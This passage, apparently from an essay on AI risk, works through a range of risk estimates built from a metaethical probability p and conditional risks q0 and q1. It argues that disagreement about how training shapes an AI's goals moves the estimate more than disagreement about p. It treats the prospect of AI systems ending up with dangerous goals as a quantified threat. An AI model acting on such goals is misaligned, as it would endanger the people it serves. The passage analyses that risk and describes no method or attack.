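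Because *p* is uncertain, the risk is better given as a range than as a single number. If *p* is between 0.02 and 0.3, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are 10 and 2 per cent, the risk is between 7.6 and 9.8 per cent, so someone who accepts those values can't dismiss the danger on metaethical grounds. But this doesn't show that the risk is about 8 or 9 per cent, because the calculation assumed a value for *q*<sub>0</sub>. With *p* back at 0.2, the risk would be 4.4 per cent if *q*<sub>0</sub> were 5 per cent and 16.4 per cent if *q*<sub>0</sub> were 20 per cent. Two people who disagree about how training shapes an AI's goals can therefore differ much more in their risk estimates than two people who disagree about whether *p* is 0.02 or 0.3.
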